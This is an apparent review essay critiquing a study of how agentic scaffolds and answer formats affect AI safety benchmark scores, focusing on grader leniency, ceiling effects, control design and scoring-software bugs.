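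Losing the answer options can't fully explain why models did worse on TruthfulQA and BBQ under map-reduce, which hides the options from the workers. In the format comparison, models did better on both benchmarks without options. A more convincing explanation for BBQ, given in the first version, is that the workers answer an open question and the final call then has to force what they wrote into one of the listed letters.

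He had also argued that map-reduce did no harm when the format was held constant, since scores within each format barely changed. The revision drops that argument. In the format study, every map-reduce call received the full question, including any options, so the experiment never withheld the options from the workers.

Map-reduce changed the overall score on AI factual recall by only −0.8 points in the full set of 500 questions, but 30.9% of the answers switched between right and wrong, more than on any other benchmark. The small overall change had made AI factual recall seem the better control. Opus's score rose from 49.2% to 60.0%. The questions have two options, so Opus started at about the level of guessing, and its score could hardly have fallen even if the scaffold had damaged its recall. Gringras first took the stable total as evidence that scaffolds affect some properties and not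 others. He now says that one common influence could still be present, with different signs and sizes on different questions.

### Could a lenient grader explain the gaps?

One objection to the format comparison is that the program scoring letters is strict and the language model grading open answers is generous. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post about the first version, Gringras uses the two controls to answer this objection. A generally lenient grader would have raised the open-ended scores on factual questions too, but scores stayed flat on one control and fell on the other.

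This would be a good argument if removing the options had no other effect on factual questions. But it makes them harder, because a model can no longer recognise the right answer or guess among four. The MMLU gap is therefore

−9.2 = leniency gain − difficulty loss

and any pair of numbers that differ by 9.2 will satisfy it. With no leniency, the questions cost the models 9.2 points. With 10 points of leniency, they cost 19.2. The first version cites earlier work by Myrzakhan and colleagues, who found that accuracy fell by about 25 points on average when they removed the options from multiple-choice questions. A loss that large here would imply about 16 points of leniency. It would probably be smaller for these stronger models, but nobody has measured it on these questions with a reliable grader.

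AI factual recall is less exposed to this problem. A model can guess yes or no about self-attention whether or not it sees two options, so if most of the questions are like that, removing the options should barely lower accuracy. But the format study used only ten factual recall questions. Five models answered each one twice per format, getting 77 out of 100 right with options and 76 without. The revised interval for the difference runs from −16 to +15 points, so the "flat" control doesn't rule out leniency nearly as large as the sycophancy gap.

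The controls also had an unsuitable rubric, because the same model graded all the open answers but followed separate instructions for each benchmark. "The passage doesn't say" is the correct answer to an ambiguous BBQ question, but a similar reply to a factual question is a failure. A grader that is too lenient toward hedging could raise the BBQ score without changing either control score, so the controls don't meet the requirement that a negative control share the bias it is meant to detect.

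In a pilot with ten BBQ questions, DeepSeek's ordinary open answers were all graded safe, but only four were when Gringras told it to choose a person. This doesn't prove that the grading was lenient, because declining to choose can be right and Gringras had picked the questions using earlier results. It does mean that the way hedged answers are graded could determine the BBQ result.

The revision concedes that the factual recall control alone can't rule out a lenient grader.

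### Gaps on a scale that ends at 100%

The ceiling effect that weakened the chatbot's electricity questions also distorts comparisons of gaps between sets of questions, even if the grader and rubric are identical. If a share Q of the answers is really correct and a lenient grader passes a share λ of the rest, then

leniency gain = λ(1 − Q)

If the grader wrongly passes 29% of bad answers everywhere, and the models' real performance on the safety questions doesn't depend on the format, the formula predicts gains of 19.2 points on sycophancy and 6.0 on TruthfulQA. Gringras observed gains of 19.6 and 5.7 points.

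So one careless grader could have produced both gaps, including the difference in their sizes, which the first version treated as a sign of how deeply each property is built into the models. The controls don't rule out such a grader. It would add 6.7 points to factual recall, which is well inside the interval. On MMLU, it would raise a true open-ended score of about 66.5% to the observed 76.2%. That true score requires a difficulty loss of 19 points, which is less than Myrzakhan and colleagues' average.

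BBQ fits less well. Its score of 94.3% leaves only 5.7 points to gain, and a grader with λ = 0.29 would add 1.7 of them, but the observed gain was 4.8. Something else must be contributing, most likely the freedom to say that the answer is unknown. BBQ has the smallest gap of the three safety benchmarks in points, but by far the largest share of its failures disappeared, about 85%, compared with 30% for sycophancy and 28% for TruthfulQA.

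This means a control has to start with about as many failures as the safety questions before anyone compares their gaps, but it isn't evidence that the grader was lenient. The first version tried to deal with this by noting that MMLU and BBQ had similar baselines and moved in opposite directions. BBQ's baseline is now 94.3%, so the two are no longer similar, and similar baselines wouldn't have removed the difficulty loss anyway. Converting the scores to odds, a common remedy for bounded scales, doesn't remove it either.

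### A test on the safety answers themselves

Measuring leniency directly on the safety questions, instead of inferring it from other questions, would solve this problem. People who can't see the grader's verdicts could read the open sycophancy answers that it passed. If leniency caused the whole 19.6-point gap, about 37% of those passes would be wrong (19.6 / 53.3), so a sample of 50 should contain around 18 mistakes. If the models really were less sycophantic, the readers should find few mistakes. Gringras agrees that a masked human regrade would be a stronger check than those he ran.

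His own checks were much weaker. A language model audited 30 open BBQ answers and found no lenient verdicts. But if leniency explained the entire revised BBQ gap, only about 5% of the passes would be wrong, and a random sample of 30 would include none of them about a fifth of the time. A second model regraded 200 answers and agreed with 90% of the verdicts, but those answers came from the main study, not the open-ended one.

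A positive control would take less work than the human regrade. The experimenter rewrites the sycophantic option from each question as an ordinary reply and sends it to the same grader with the same rubric. The careless grader in the calculation would pass about 29 of every 100 such replies. Short planted replies may be easier to judge than the long, hedged ones that models write, so the human regrade would still be needed even if the grader caught the planted replies.

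### When the evaluation software changes the score

Format is one of many choices evaluators make before testing a model. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) varied the prompt template, the randomness of the output, the number of worked examples and the scoring method for three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On BBQ, XSTest and ToxiGen, a test of implicit hate speech, these choices explained at least as much of the variation in scores as the choice of model did. On TruthfulQA, the choice of model explained more. On XSTest, changing the settings could produce any of the six possible rankings of the three models. These results depend on which models were compared, because a wider range of sizes would leave more variation for the choice of model to explain.

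In a separate case study, Li and colleagues ran one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through three widely used evaluation packages with nominally the same settings. Its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ, about ten times Gringras's equivalence margin. The packages differed in what they measured. For example, one compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each answer, while another compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. Li and colleagues therefore take the result as evidence that tasks with the same name can differ between packages, and don't attribute the gap to any single setting.

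Using the same package for every arm removes this problem only if the package treats every arm's replies alike. Gringras found a case where it didn't on the factual control questions. Two agent frameworks, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, differed by 48 points on AI factual recall. CrewAI's replies were usually a single letter, while the Agents SDK's averaged 765 characters and often began with phrases such as "I can determine that". The scoring program had read the pronoun "I" as an answer of option I. Once Gringras restricted the program to valid letters, the gap fell to 15 points, which he also attributes to response format. He found the error by reading the replies next to their scores, after his analysis of hundreds of alternative statistical choices had not detected it.
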